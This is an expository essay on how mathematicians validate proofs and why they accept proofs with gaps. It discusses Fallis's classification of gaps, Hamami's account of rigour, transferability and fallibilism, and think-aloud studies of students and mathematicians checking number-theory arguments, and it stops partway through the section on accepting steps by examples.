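# How mathematicians check proofs, why they accept proofs with gaps, and what this means for AI-written proofs

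## What checking a proof means and what a gap is

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved, and a proof is deductive reasoning that starts from accepted statements and ends with the theorem. The proof entitles other mathematicians to rely on the theorem, so somebody has to read it and decide whether the reasoning holds. Almost every written proof leaves out some of the reasoning. Readers supply it themselves and then accept the proof much as if it had been written out. Philosophers have tried to explain why this works, and researchers in mathematics education have watched mathematicians do it. Accepting proofs with missing reasoning has also become a practical concern because AI systems now write proofs, which can look complete even when a crucial step is missing or wrong.

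### Proofs and formal derivations

The word "proof" can mean two rather different things. One is the text in a journal or textbook, a mixture of prose and formulas written for people who know the field. The other is a formal derivation, which is written in a formal language and in which every step follows an explicit rule. Alama and Kahle describe such a derivation as running from the axioms to the proposition "in a gap-free way". A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks formal derivations mechanically, so it needs to be given what ordinary prose omits. *Interpreting Naproche* discusses a checker designed for proofs in something close to normal mathematical English, but acknowledges that a completely unadjusted text will usually not pass.

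How the two objects relate is disputed. Weber, in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, sets out three views of what a proof is. Formalists take it to be a sequence of logical steps from axioms or, in a milder version, an argument that somebody could rewrite that way without changing its substance. Others say that a proof is whatever convinces a mathematician who knows the subject. The third view is that an argument becomes a proof when a community accepts it. These views can overlap, and some philosophers want an argument to meet more than one of these standards. *Rigour and proof* offers no single definition of proof, only an account of rigorous proof, the standard in much of modern mathematics.

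Whether an argument with a missing step counts as a proof depends on which view one takes. Under the strict formalist reading, it is not yet a proof. Under the milder version, it may be one if the step could be written in. If the test is conviction, the answer depends on who is reading. If the test is acceptance, it depends on what the community lets an author leave out. Weber points out that none of the three views explains how a reader actually decides whether an argument is a proof.

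### Reading to check and reading to understand

Proof validation means reading a purported proof to decide whether it is valid, while proof comprehension means reading a proof to understand it, initially assuming it is valid. Referees and lecturers marking homework are supposed to validate. A student working through a textbook proof is mostly trying to comprehend it. The student initially trusts the source, so if a line makes no sense, they will suspect their own understanding first. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the two because readers with different goals may well read differently.

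Selden and Selden (2003) write in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* that validating a proof can include asking and answering questions, recalling definitions and theorems, and building sub-proofs, which are small rigorous arguments that justify a single step. The validation is often much longer than the proof itself, and part of the process is not conscious. They also insist that the reader must actively agree to each claim. A reader who passes over a line without testing it has made an error of validation, even if the line is correct.

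They remark that a reader who validates a proof often produces a new text, on paper or in the head, by adding calculations and sub-proofs. If this expanded version seems correct, the reader counts the original as correct too, even though the version tested is partly the reader's own work.

### A true step without its reason

The first specimen is an undergraduate's argument for the elementary theorem that, for any positive integer n, if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. The argument is lightly reworded here and called the five-line proof below. "3 divides n" means that n is a multiple of 3.

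1. Let n be an integer with n² = 3x for some integer x.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Since n² = 3x, also n·n = 3x.
4. Thus 3 divides n.
5. So if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

The first three lines state the same fact in three notations, and the last line repeats the theorem. The proof depends entirely on line 4, but nothing above that line shows why 3 should divide n.

Line 4 is still true. The missing reason is a standard theorem, often called Euclid's lemma: if a prime p divides a product ab, then p divides a or p divides b. Here p = 3 and a = b = n, so since 3 divides n·n, it divides n.

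The word "prime" is essential to that lemma. If 3 is replaced by 4 throughout the five lines, they read just as smoothly but now claim that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n². This is false for n = 6, since 4 divides 36 but not 6. The version with 3 can be repaired and the version with 4 cannot, for a reason that lies entirely in the part the student did not write.

How large the omission is depends on what the reader may assume. Selden and Selden, who labelled this argument "The Gap" and did not accept it as a proof, held that filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. For a reader who may not use Euclid's lemma that is about right. Such a reader might argue that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some integer k, and compute

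(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1,
(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1.

If n is not a multiple of 3, it leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3. Either way n² leaves remainder 1, so it is not a multiple of 3. This is a complete proof and the core of the two-case proof, another student's clumsier attempt at the same theorem. For a reader who may use Euclid's lemma, one extra line is enough. Weber distinguishes whether a theorem is true (its content) from whether the community in question has established it (its status). Nobody doubts that Euclid's lemma is true, but its status in an introductory course is less clear, and the mathematicians who have judged the five-line proof have disagreed about it.

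### A step that is false

Weber constructed the second specimen, the prime argument, as a foil to place among genuine proofs. It concerns primes of the form 4k + 1, that is, primes such as 5, 13 and 17 that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The theorem says that there are infinitely many of them. Again lightly reworded, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose only finitely many primes have the form 4k + 1.
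2. List them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
3. Let a = p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 4.
4. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
5. Any number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does so too.
6. Each pᵢ divides the product p₁p₂⋯pₙ, but no pᵢ divides 4.
7. So no pᵢ divides a.
8. So a leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, yet has no prime factor that does.
9. This is a contradiction.

The plan resembles Euclid's proof that the primes never run out: assume a complete list, build a number that no prime on the list divides, and find a prime factor that ought to have been there. It fails at line 5. The number 9 is 2·4 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. Inglis and Alcock name the same counterexample. Nor is 9 a freak. Any two numbers that leave remainder 3 multiply to one that leaves remainder 1, since

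(4j + 3)(4k + 3) = 4(4jk + 3j + 3k + 2) + 1,

and so 21 = 3·7 and 33 = 3·11 refute the line as well.

Line 5 fails even for numbers built the way line 3 builds a. If the list contains only the prime 5, then a is 5 + 4 = 9 = 3·3. If it contains 5 and 13, then a is 5·13 + 4 = 69 = 3·23. The primes 3 and 23 both leave remainder 3.

The theorem is true, though. A standard proof uses (2p₁p₂⋯pₙ)² + 1 in place of a and relies on a different fact, that every odd prime dividing a number of the form m² + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. So a reader who knows that the theorem is true still doesn't know whether the prime argument proves it.

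The five-line proof has a gap, a place where a proof states a conclusion without giving the reasoning that leads to it. The conclusion may still be true, as it is in this proof. The prime argument contains a false step, a statement that is untrue or does not follow, rather than one that the author merely left unjustified. A step can be false even when its conclusion is true. For example, "13 is odd, so 13 is prime" ends with a true statement, but being odd does not make a number prime.

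A gap and a false step are logically quite different, but they can look the same on the page. Line 4 of the five-line proof and line 5 of the prime argument are both confident assertions given without a reason, and a reader can tell the gap from the false step only by trying to supply the reason.

### What the reader has to do at each line

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" in 1958 for whatever justifies the move from evidence to conclusion. In a proof, the warrant is the principle that allows the next line to follow from earlier ones. Keith Weber and Lara Alcock argued in 2005 that authors often leave the warrant for the reader to infer, and that the reader must then ask whether the inferred principle is valid and whether the relevant mathematical community would accept it. Inglis and Alcock build on this, saying that at each line the reader has to decide whether a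 warrant is needed, infer the one the author intended, and judge it.

This threefold task is part of line-by-line checking, also called zooming in. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) describes two other approaches, reading in larger modules and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof. A reader who zooms in has to repeat the threefold task many times, even in nine short lines.

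In the prime argument, line 3 needs no warrant because it only defines a, and an author may define what they like. Line 2 relies on the fact that finitely many things can be written in a list. Line 4 relies on the facts that a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 also leaves remainder 1, and that adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Line 7 relies on the principle that a number dividing both a and p₁p₂⋯pₙ must divide their difference, which is 4. The author states none of these warrants, so the argument has several gaps besides its false step. A competent reader fills each gap in a moment and is right to do so. The false step, line 5, comes among these lines and looks much like them.

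The second part of the task, inferring the intended warrant, is surprisingly hard for the five-line proof. The student may have had Euclid's lemma in mind, or may have believed that any number dividing n² must divide n, which is false (4 divides 6² but not 6). The text fits both. A reader who supplies the lemma repairs the argument, but may credit the student with knowledge the student lacked. Inglis and Alcock note that finding any warrant that works, even if it isn't the author's, can be enough to accept a step, whereas rejecting a step because its warrant is bad seems to require knowing which warrant the author intended.

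Now suppose that a reader treats line 5 of the prime argument just as helpfully, assuming that a routine reason exists and looking for it. It is true that every number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. (Its prime factors are all odd, so each leaves remainder 1 or 3, and if they all left remainder 1, so would their product.) A reader who half remembers this could wrongly apply it to remainder 1. Or the reader might try a few examples. Eight of the eleven numbers from 5 to 45 that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 satisfy line 5, so a reader could test 5, 13 and 17 and miss the counterexample 9.

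A reader who made either mistake would have an expanded argument that seemed complete, and would accept the original because of it. The danger is hypothetical, since every mathematician who judged the prime argument in the studies by Weber and by Inglis and Alcock rejected it. Still, gap-filling, the reader's act of supplying a missing warrant or argument, can make an invalid step seem justified as well as justify a valid one. A reader can find a correct reason for line 4 of the five-line proof, but none exists for line 5 of the prime argument, so whatever the reader supplies to support it will contain an error of the reader's own.

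When a colleague's proof omits a reason, the reader often has some grounds to expect that a correct one exists. William Thurston, in a passage that Weber quotes, recalled that as a graduate student he was suspicious of results that everyone used and nobody had written down. He found that people, when asked, could give explanations and proofs, or point to someone who would. When such an author leaves a gap, somebody has the missing argument. When is it reasonable for a reader to supply what an author left out, and does the answer change if the author is an AI system?

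## Why written proofs leave steps out

When mathematicians leave steps out of a journal article, it is usually because readers who know the field can work them out, and including them would make the main idea harder to follow. But mathematicians also leave out steps they have never worked out themselves, and their colleagues accept many of these proofs too. *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (Fallis, 2003) drew attention to this practice, and philosophers have since disagreed about which gaps are legitimate and why.

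### Three kinds of gap

Fallis classifies gaps in proofs by what the author has in mind and has checked. Hamami quotes and analyses this classification in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. An author who has a complete argument in mind but doesn't write all of it down leaves an enthymematic gap. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise.) For example, in their textbook proof that √2 is irrational, G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright go from "a² is even" to "a is even" without giving a reason. They obviously knew one and expected readers to find it.

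An untraversed gap is one that the author has not tried to check directly, step by basic step. Kurt Gödel first published his second incompleteness theorem with a large gap of this kind, and Fallis uses it as an example. Gödel's first theorem concerns a formal system T and a sentence G, which amounts to "T does not prove G". It shows that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. If the proof of this can be carried out inside T, then T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem. This argument requires carrying out the first theorem's proof inside T, but Gödel had given that proof only informally, and a full proof of the second theorem came later.

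Sometimes nobody has worked through the missing part. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, reports two more of Fallis's examples. Mathematicians rely on "folk theorems" for which nobody has published a complete and correct proof, and in real analysis and category theory they cite slightly modified versions of standard theorems that nobody has verified. Thurston found as a graduate student that somebody could always explain the unwritten results, but there may be nobody to ask about an unverified modification.

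An author makes an inferential gap when the argument they have in mind is not a proof. Despite the name, this mistake is closer to a false step than to an omission. De Toffoli recalls the best-known modern case in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021). In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A serious flaw came to light within months, and Wiles needed about a year of work with Richard Taylor to get round it.

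Line 4 of the five-line proof could contain any of these gaps. The gap is enthymematic if the student was thinking of Euclid's lemma, inferential if the student was relying on the false principle about divisors of n², and untraversed if the student just felt sure and didn't check. An author who believes a false step, such as line 5 of the prime argument, has left an inferential gap, even if someone else could easily repair it. Fallis's categories are hard to apply to an AI system's proof because it isn't clear what would count as the argument the author had in mind.

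Hamami objects that Fallis's list is incomplete. Euclid drew some conclusions from diagrams, and readers accepted them for about two thousand years. Modern mathematicians see gaps in those proofs, although Euclid made no mistake by the standards of the time, hid nothing and skipped no check. Hamami keeps Fallis's three categories and adds a fourth, the rigorization gap, which appears when standards change. A proof can therefore acquire a gap long after its author has finished it.

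### Why certainty does not settle the matter

Fallis also used gaps to argue against the idea that mathematicians insist on proofs because proofs give certainty. Mathematicians accept proofs with missing steps but refuse to accept a probabilistic test as proof, even when its chance of error is tiny.

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number n is prime by picking numbers below n at random and doing a quick calculation with each. A prime n passes every time, while a composite n fails for at least three quarters of the numbers that could be picked. A composite n therefore passes with all k independent picks with probability at most (1/4)ᵏ, which is less than one in a billion for 15 picks.

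By comparison, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of certain algebraic structures, takes up roughly 10,000 pages across hundreds of publications. Easwaran, setting out Fallis's argument, says that a proof of this size almost certainly contains invalid steps, though there is good reason to think mathematicians can fix them. Nobody should be sure to one part in a billion that the whole proof is right. If acceptance depended on the degree of certainty, mathematicians would have to accept the test or reject the classification.

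A defender of certainty can make the weaker claim that a deductive proof guarantees its conclusion provided that nobody has made a mistake, whereas a random test can mislead someone who has done everything correctly. Fallis replies that a proof with unchecked gaps does not give this guarantee either. Easwaran raises another problem with the claim. If "mistake" just means drawing a conclusion that does not follow, the guarantee would still hold for an author who jumped from the axioms straight to a true theorem with no argument.

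Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, concluded that none of the proposed aims of mathematical knowledge explains why mathematicians accept only deductive proofs. The argument shows that certainty alone can't explain where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable proofs. They may still have a reason for drawing it there, and later writers have tried to find one.

### Proofs that somebody could formalise

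Many mathematicians would say that a gap is harmless if somebody could fill it completely. The standard view, as philosophers call it, is that a proof is rigorous if and only if a routine translation would turn it into a formal derivation. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane held this view, as did Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who wrote under that name.

The standard view depends on the word "routine", as Hamami shows by considering the alternatives. If every step needs an actual derivation, nearly all published proofs are full of gaps. If a derivation only has to exist, hardly anything is a gap. An author could state the axioms, write "hence the prime number theorem" and stop, because a derivation of that theorem exists. The standard view therefore needs a requirement between these two, and in that earlier paper Hamami thought that nobody had said clearly what it was.

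Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* later gave a precise version, which separates how readers judge a proof from the standard the proof has to meet. Readers break a step that isn't obvious into smaller ones. In the √2 proof, a student who doesn't see why a must be even might suppose that a is odd, write a = 2k + 1, and compute a² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also odd. The author may leave this work to the reader provided that the method for finding the missing steps is common knowledge in the field and works in a reasonable time.

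Readers break a proof down until they reach steps they recognise at once. Hamami explains this recognition by training. Students start with axioms and elementary rules of logic, and whenever they derive a conclusion from premises, they may keep the pattern as a new rule. Someone who has proved that a is even whenever a² is can then go from "X² is even" to "X is even" in one move. Judging a proof rigorous means reducing every step to moves like this.

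If readers apply their rules correctly in this procedure, a formal derivation exists, even if they have never thought about one. Earlier steps established each rule, so one can replace the rule with those steps, and those with earlier ones, until only the starting axioms and elementary logic remain, and then write the result in a formal language. This process ends because the reader built each rule in finitely many steps, which also answers the philosopher Yehuda Rav's worry that filling in steps between steps might never end.

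The logician John Alan Robinson objected that in practice the translation is not routine. It often takes ingenuity and feels like solving a new mathematical problem. Hamami replies that "routine" means that a mechanical procedure exists, whether or not it is easy to carry out. The definition then survives the objection, but if nobody carries out the procedure, the possible derivation gives no independent check on the reader, and the assurance comes entirely from the reader's skill.

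Rav and Brendan Larvor raise a deeper objection, that informal steps convince mathematicians directly. Rav describes a reader who cannot see why B follows from A, and who thinks about the background theory and the meaning of the terms until they find a path from A to B. This reader does not seem to be searching for a derivation. In *How to think about informal proofs* (2011), Larvor argues that such inferences depend on their content as well as their logical form, and that mathematicians reason by acting on diagrams and models as well as on sentences. Formalising such an argument might lose part of what made it convincing.

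Hamami concedes that, on the precise version too, the informal steps convince the reader and many of the rules apply only to a particular subject. Larvor's example is Euclid's use of the fact that no number greater than 1 divides both n and n + 1, which Hamami treats as one more learned rule, restricted to whole numbers. Hamami answers the worry about what gets lost by comparing the translation to compiling a computer program, which need not preserve the way the programmer thought. Treating a step as a learned rule works well for Euclid's fact, but it is less clear what the rule would be when somebody reasons by redrawing a diagram.

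The remaining dispute is partly factual, since it concerns whether mathematicians really check steps by matching them to rules they already have. *Rigour and proof* sides with the critics because new proofs often contain inferences unlike any before them, but it still defends the conclusion that rigorous proofs can be formalised. Hamami agrees that the question needs empirical evidence.

On the precise version, the five-line proof is rigorous in a community whose members can all supply Euclid's lemma, but may not be in a first-year class that hasn't reached it. The prime argument isn't rigorous in any community, because no correct sequence of steps leads to line 5. Even if somebody could repair it, the original would still fail, because the translation may only expand the existing argument and a repair would replace part of it. All of this assumes that readers reason correctly, but a reader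 who has learned a false rule will apply it as easily as a true one.

### Proofs as indicators of derivations

Jody Azzouni also connects proofs with derivations, but argues that an ordinary proof indicates that derivations exist and is not itself an abbreviated or sketched derivation. This view is meant to explain why mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is valid can usually settle the matter, with one persuading the other or admitting a flaw. Their agreement is less surprising if both are responding to the same underlying derivations.

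Fenner Tanswell objects that one informal proof can correspond to many different derivations. In the five-line proof, for example, a derivation could fill line 4 with Euclid's lemma or with the calculation about remainders that the two-case proof relies on. Anyone who says that the text indicates a derivation would need to explain which of these it indicates, and what stops a text from indicating a faulty derivation as well as a good one.

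Hamami defends the standard view by saying that the text picks out whichever derivations the routine translation would produce, and that it doesn't matter if there may be several. A defender of Azzouni could give the same answer, but would then also need the learned rules, and those rules might explain the agreement without derivations. *Rigour and proof* takes roughly this approach, explaining agreement by how mathematicians learn to recognise valid steps.

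On Azzouni's view, a true step given without a reason is acceptable if the text still points a competent reader to a derivation. A false step can prevent the text from doing this, even when a derivation exists. The theorem about primes of the form 4k + 1 has derivations, but the prime argument does not lead to them because its line 5 is false.

### What a reader can check without trusting the author

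Easwaran accepts Fallis's case against certainty and looks for the difference in what the author conveys to the reader. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert, given what they already know, can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without having to trust the author about anything.

The Miller–Rabin test fails this condition. The reader can repeat every calculation if the author publishes them along with the numbers used. But up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may pass the test, so a dishonest author could list only those. The evidence is good only if the author chose the numbers at random, which the reader has to take on trust. Readers can rerun the test with their own numbers, but they are then relying on new evidence instead of the author's proof.

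Easwaran allows a transferable proof to have gaps if relevant experts can see them and still find the argument convincing, so which gaps are acceptable varies from one community to another. A set theorist may accept "a straightforward application of the Axiom of Choice" where an algebraist wants details. Easwaran also requires the omitted step to be valid. The experts' reaction cannot guarantee this, because a whole field can be wrong about what is obvious, as arguably happened in real analysis in the early nineteenth century. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) found from interviews that refereeing limits some of the gaps authors leave on purpose.

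By this test, the five-line proof transfers easily to anyone who knows Euclid's lemma, but not to a beginner, who would have to find the main idea alone. The prime argument transfers to nobody, because an expert who considers line 5 properly will see that the line is false.

In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis agrees that shared aims matter but argues that the ones transferability serves cannot explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely, since other sciences get by with experiments that colleagues can repeat. Easwaran had already allowed for this objection by offering transferability mainly as a description of what mathematicians accept and leaving open whether they ought to insist on it. The description is attractive when the author is a stranger or a machine, because a competent reader can check a transferable proof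 without knowing anything about where it came from.

### When the proof needs repair

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell start from proofs that contain mistakes, such as the classification of finite simple groups. They call a proof fixable if experts could correct its errors without devising significant new mathematics. This fits how mathematicians talk about the classification, whose flaws they expect to be able to fix.

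But philosophers have since pointed out that fixability and transferability conflict. Suppose a proof has an error that breaks the argument, and existing techniques are enough to repair it, but the repair isn't obvious. The proof is fixable but not transferable, because an expert who reads it carefully will get stuck at the error and have to search for a repair that is neither in the text nor routine. If mathematicians accept even one proof like this, they do not require every accepted proof to be transferable.

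One response is to deny that mathematicians ever accept such proofs, but this is hard to reconcile with the classification. Another is to treat the whole community as the reader, with different people checking different parts. That deals with a proof too long for one person, but it doesn't put the missing repair into the text. A more promising response is to weaken the requirement. Every step should still be open to checking, which rules out the random tests, but the proof only has to be correct in outline, with errors the community could repair.

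The words "in outline" are needed because fixability alone is too weak a requirement. A lecturer can turn almost any confused exam answer about a standard theorem into a proof, but that doesn't make the answer acceptable. It is hard to say, though, which parts of a proof belong to its outline. The prime argument can be fixed with known mathematics, by substituting the number and the fact about prime factors that the standard proof uses. This repair keeps the plan borrowed from Euclid but changes the two things that were specific to this theorem, so it seems more natural to say that the repairer has written a different proof.

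Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid because they disagree about how much of the argument a reader would have to supply. In 1887 Camille Jordan published a proof that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Oswald Veblen called it flawed in 1905 and claimed to give the first rigorous proof. About a century later Thomas Hales argued that Jordan's proof had been basically valid, though it needed some polish.

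A proof can therefore be fixable even if it leaves a true step unproved, provided that experts know how to prove that step. A proof with a false step can also be fixable if the step can be repaired, and the criterion is most lenient and most dependent on trust in this case. Readers who accept a proof as fixable without fixing it are predicting that somebody could fix it.

### Justification from a flawed proof

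De Toffoli asks what a mathematician is entitled to believe when an argument contains an error that nobody has found yet. The answer relies on simil-proofs, which are arguments that look like proofs to the relevant experts. Somebody must have checked all the parts of a simil-proof and accepted it, it must broadly meet the standards of the community it addresses, and people with the right training must be able to grasp its content and supposed correctness from a presentation of it. Many simil-proofs are proofs, but some are not. On De Toffoli's account, a mathematician has mathematical justification for a theorem by having a simil-proof of it. This includes being able to answer challenges and being ready to give up a step that turns out to be indefensible.

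Max Dehn published an argument in 1910 for a result about three-dimensional spaces, now called Dehn's lemma, and others used it to prove further theorems. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos published the first complete proof in 1957. De Toffoli thinks it plausible that Dehn was justified in believing the lemma before 1929. Dehn had been careful, had published his argument, and had convinced the people best placed to object.

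De Toffoli imagines a mathematician called Gianna, who forms mathematical beliefs by an extremely reliable mechanism that nobody, including Gianna, can inspect. Her reliability would not be enough, because when she is wrong, nobody can find out where. A shareable argument can also be wrong, but other people can examine and correct it.

An infallibilist will say that a flawed argument only seemed to justify its conclusion. Barton (2022), in *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications*, grants that this may be a legitimate notion of justification, but replies that mathematicians cannot work with it because they have no infallible way of telling whether they have met it. Barton then points out that, oddly, the fallibilist view allows someone to have a justified belief in a true theorem without knowing that the theorem is true.

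Philosophers call such situations Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who described the problem in 1963. In an example from Linda Zagzebski, a woman mistakes her husband's brother for her husband and concludes that her husband is in the living room. Her husband is in the room, but out of sight, so her reasonable belief is true only by luck.

Barton's mathematical example comes from Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist. Voevodsky wrote an influential paper in 1992–93 whose main results depended on a lemma. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the lemma's proof was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker, more complicated lemma was enough for every application, and a corrected version appeared in 2006. On Barton's reading, Voevodsky and the mathematicians who used the results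 in the meantime had justified true beliefs, but not knowledge.

On the fallibilist account, a false but repairable step can support a justified belief until somebody exposes it. After that, anyone who still believes the theorem needs the repair or another reason. A true step with no written reason is less of a problem if the person relying on it could defend it when asked. The student who wrote the five-line proof might or might not be able to do that. Anyone who relied on the prime argument would have to give it up once a colleague raised the case of 9.

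The account is reassuring only to the extent that mathematicians check proofs carefully. De Toffoli warns against simply counting the people who have accepted a proof, because their judgements are seldom independent. Voevodsky reported that from 1993 onwards several groups of mathematicians studied his paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing a mistake in it.

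## Mathematicians thinking aloud as they check proofs

According to Hamami, readers check a step by reducing it to rules they have already learned. One way to test this is to ask people to think aloud while they check a proof. Education researchers tried this first with students, who did badly, and later with mathematicians.

### What students did

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates for about an hour each, four or five weeks into a course on how to write proofs. The students were all studying mathematics or preparing to teach it in secondary schools. Each first tried to prove that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is, and two succeeded. All eight then read four arguments for the same theorem, written by students from an earlier year, and decided whether each was a proof.

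The five-line proof and the two-case proof were among the four. Another, the odd-even argument, uses odd and even cases, which are irrelevant to multiples of 3, and contains mistakes in both. The converse argument assumes what it is supposed to prove by setting n = 3m in its second line. Selden and Selden accepted only the two-case proof.

After a first reading, the students agreed with them in 15 of 32 judgements. Selden and Selden concluded that the students would probably have done about as well on a test by guessing. That comparison treats nine "unsure" answers as failures. Of the 23 definite answers, 15 were right, a higher rate but still not clearly better than chance.

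By the end of the interview, the students were right 26 times out of 32. The interviewer, who also taught their course, never told them which arguments were proofs, but did ask questions, explain conventions and agree to overlook small slips. In the last round, the interviewer stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. The improvement therefore shows what these students could do with prompting, but is weak evidence of how they would check a proof alone.

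Many of the students relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One judged the converse argument to be a proof and noted that it was the easiest of the four to understand. Another read it aloud, called it a proof and discussed its details, then said after half a minute of silence that it wasn't one. When asked how they read proofs, the students described careful step-by-step checking, but they mostly caught errors in notation and algebra and seldom noticed that an argument had the wrong overall structure.

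In 2005, Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave thirteen mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis. Weber reports that six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason, so counting verdicts alone would have overstated the students' success. Alcock and Weber also found that most of the students did not infer and check the warrants in the proof.

### Eight mathematicians and eight arguments

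Selden and Selden said that mathematicians can validate such proofs reliably, but they had not tested this. Weber did so in a 2008 study of eight mathematics professors at a regional university in the southern United States. All were active researchers who had refereed for journals and had spent three to ten years on a mathematics faculty. They worked in topology, real analysis, algebra, combinatorics and applied mathematics. All the arguments they checked were in number theory, which was nobody's research field but played a significant part in the work of the two algebraists and the combinatorialist.

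The mathematicians first read the same four student arguments, one at a time, and thought aloud until they reached a verdict on each. Six finished all four in less than ten minutes. Weber then gave them up to 45 minutes for four harder arguments, describing these as the kind a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Three were valid proofs, two of them adapted from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and the other was the prime argument. Only three participants reached the third harder argument, and two reached the fourth. The session ended with general questions about how they read proofs.

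Both studies used the same student arguments, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows how many readers, out of eight, agreed with Selden and Selden about each argument.

| Argument | Accepted by Selden and Selden? | Students, first reading | Students, end of interview | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-even argument | No | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Two-case proof | Yes | 5 | 8 | 7 |
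| Five-line proof | No | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Converse argument | No | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Excluding the five-line proof, the mathematicians agreed with Selden and Selden 23 times out of 24, compared with 11 out of 24 for the students on first reading. In the one exception, a mathematician rejected the two-case proof because its first three lines were so awkward.

The difference is largest for the converse argument. One mathematician reached the second line, remarked that the student was assuming the conclusion, and immediately rejected the argument. This was a little hasty, because, as Selden and Selden note, an unwarranted assumption does no harm if the rest of the argument never uses it. But the converse argument does use it, and the mathematicians evidently saw no need to read on with an open mind. Seven of the eight usually looked over an argument's structure in this way before checking its lines.

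### What happened at each line

Weber went through the transcripts and counted every occasion on which a participant read an assertion that could reasonably be judged right or wrong. Assumptions and definitions did not count. There were 225 such occasions:

- 122 times the reader accepted the assertion at once, without comment.
- 77 times the reader was unsure at first, but then gave an explanation and accepted it.
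- 20 times the reader rejected the assertion.
- 6 times the reader could not decide.

These figures do not measure how well the mathematicians found errors. The mathematicians rejected whole arguments 30 times but rejected only 20 assertions, presumably because the count of assertions leaves out assumptions such as the one in the converse argument.

Of the 77 explanations, 71 concern the harder arguments. In 15 cases, the reader built a sub-proof, which Weber defined as an argument that would be a valid proof after minor changes in how it was written. In 33, the reader gave an informal argument that used relevant properties of the numbers but left out substantial details. In 19, the reader relied only on examples. The other 10 explanations did not fit any category.

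Several of these explanations come from one proof, about perfect numbers. A number n is perfect if all its divisors, including n itself, add up to 2n. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The theorem says that an odd perfect number must leave remainder 1 or 9 on division by 12. The first half of the proof shows that a perfect number cannot leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Reworded, it goes like this:

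1. Suppose that n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Then n is not a perfect square.
2. So the divisors of n form pairs, d and n/d, with d smaller than √n and n/d larger.
3. The two numbers in a pair multiply to n, so one of them leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and the other leaves remainder 3.
4. So 4 divides the sum of each pair, and therefore the sum of all the divisors.
5. But 2n leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, so the divisors do not add up to 2n, and n is not perfect.

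The participant whom Weber calls Mathematician A stopped at the claim in line 1 that n is not a square. Since n is odd, it could only be the square of an odd number, so A wrote

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1,

and saw that the square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, never 3. Weber counts this as a sub-proof.

At line 3 the same mathematician was less thorough, and only asked how else two remainders could multiply to give 3. Mathematician A could have proved the point by checking the possibilities. Both 1·1 and 3·3 leave remainder 1, and any product with an even factor is even, so only 1·3 works. Instead, Mathematician A went on reading. Weber counts the remark as an informal argument because it contains the main idea but not the calculation.

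Informal arguments were more than twice as common as sub-proofs. This partly supports the critics of the standard view, since readers were usually satisfied before they had anything like a complete chain of steps. But it doesn't refute Hamami, because an expert who asks how else the remainders could give 3 may already know the few products involved, and then the remark would be a quick reference to a learned rule.

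### Accepting a step because of examples

The 19 acceptances that relied on examples are harder to explain if readers fill gaps by deduction. Weber sorted them by how the reader used the examples.

In four cases the reader worked through several examples, noticed a pattern and accepted the general claim. Mathematician H did this with the claim about squares that Mathematician A had proved. H squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, found that the squares leave remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0 when divided by 4, and guessed that a square always leaves 0 or 1. H then tried 24, whose square leaves remainder 0, and accepted the line.

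The guess is correct, but the last test was not much use, because the proof relies on no odd square leaving remainder 3, and 24 is even. H's only evidence about odd squares was 5² and 7².

In seven cases a single example showed the reader why the claim was true in general. Mathematician D did not understand line 2 of the proof about perfect numbers, and tried it on n = 8. The divisors of 8 are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15. Only 1 and 2 are smaller than √8, and pairing each with the divisor that multiplies it to 8 gives (1 + 8) + (2 + 4) = 15. Mathematician D then saw that this works because when two numbers multiply to 8, one must be smaller than √8 and the other larger, an explanation that does not depend on the number being 8.

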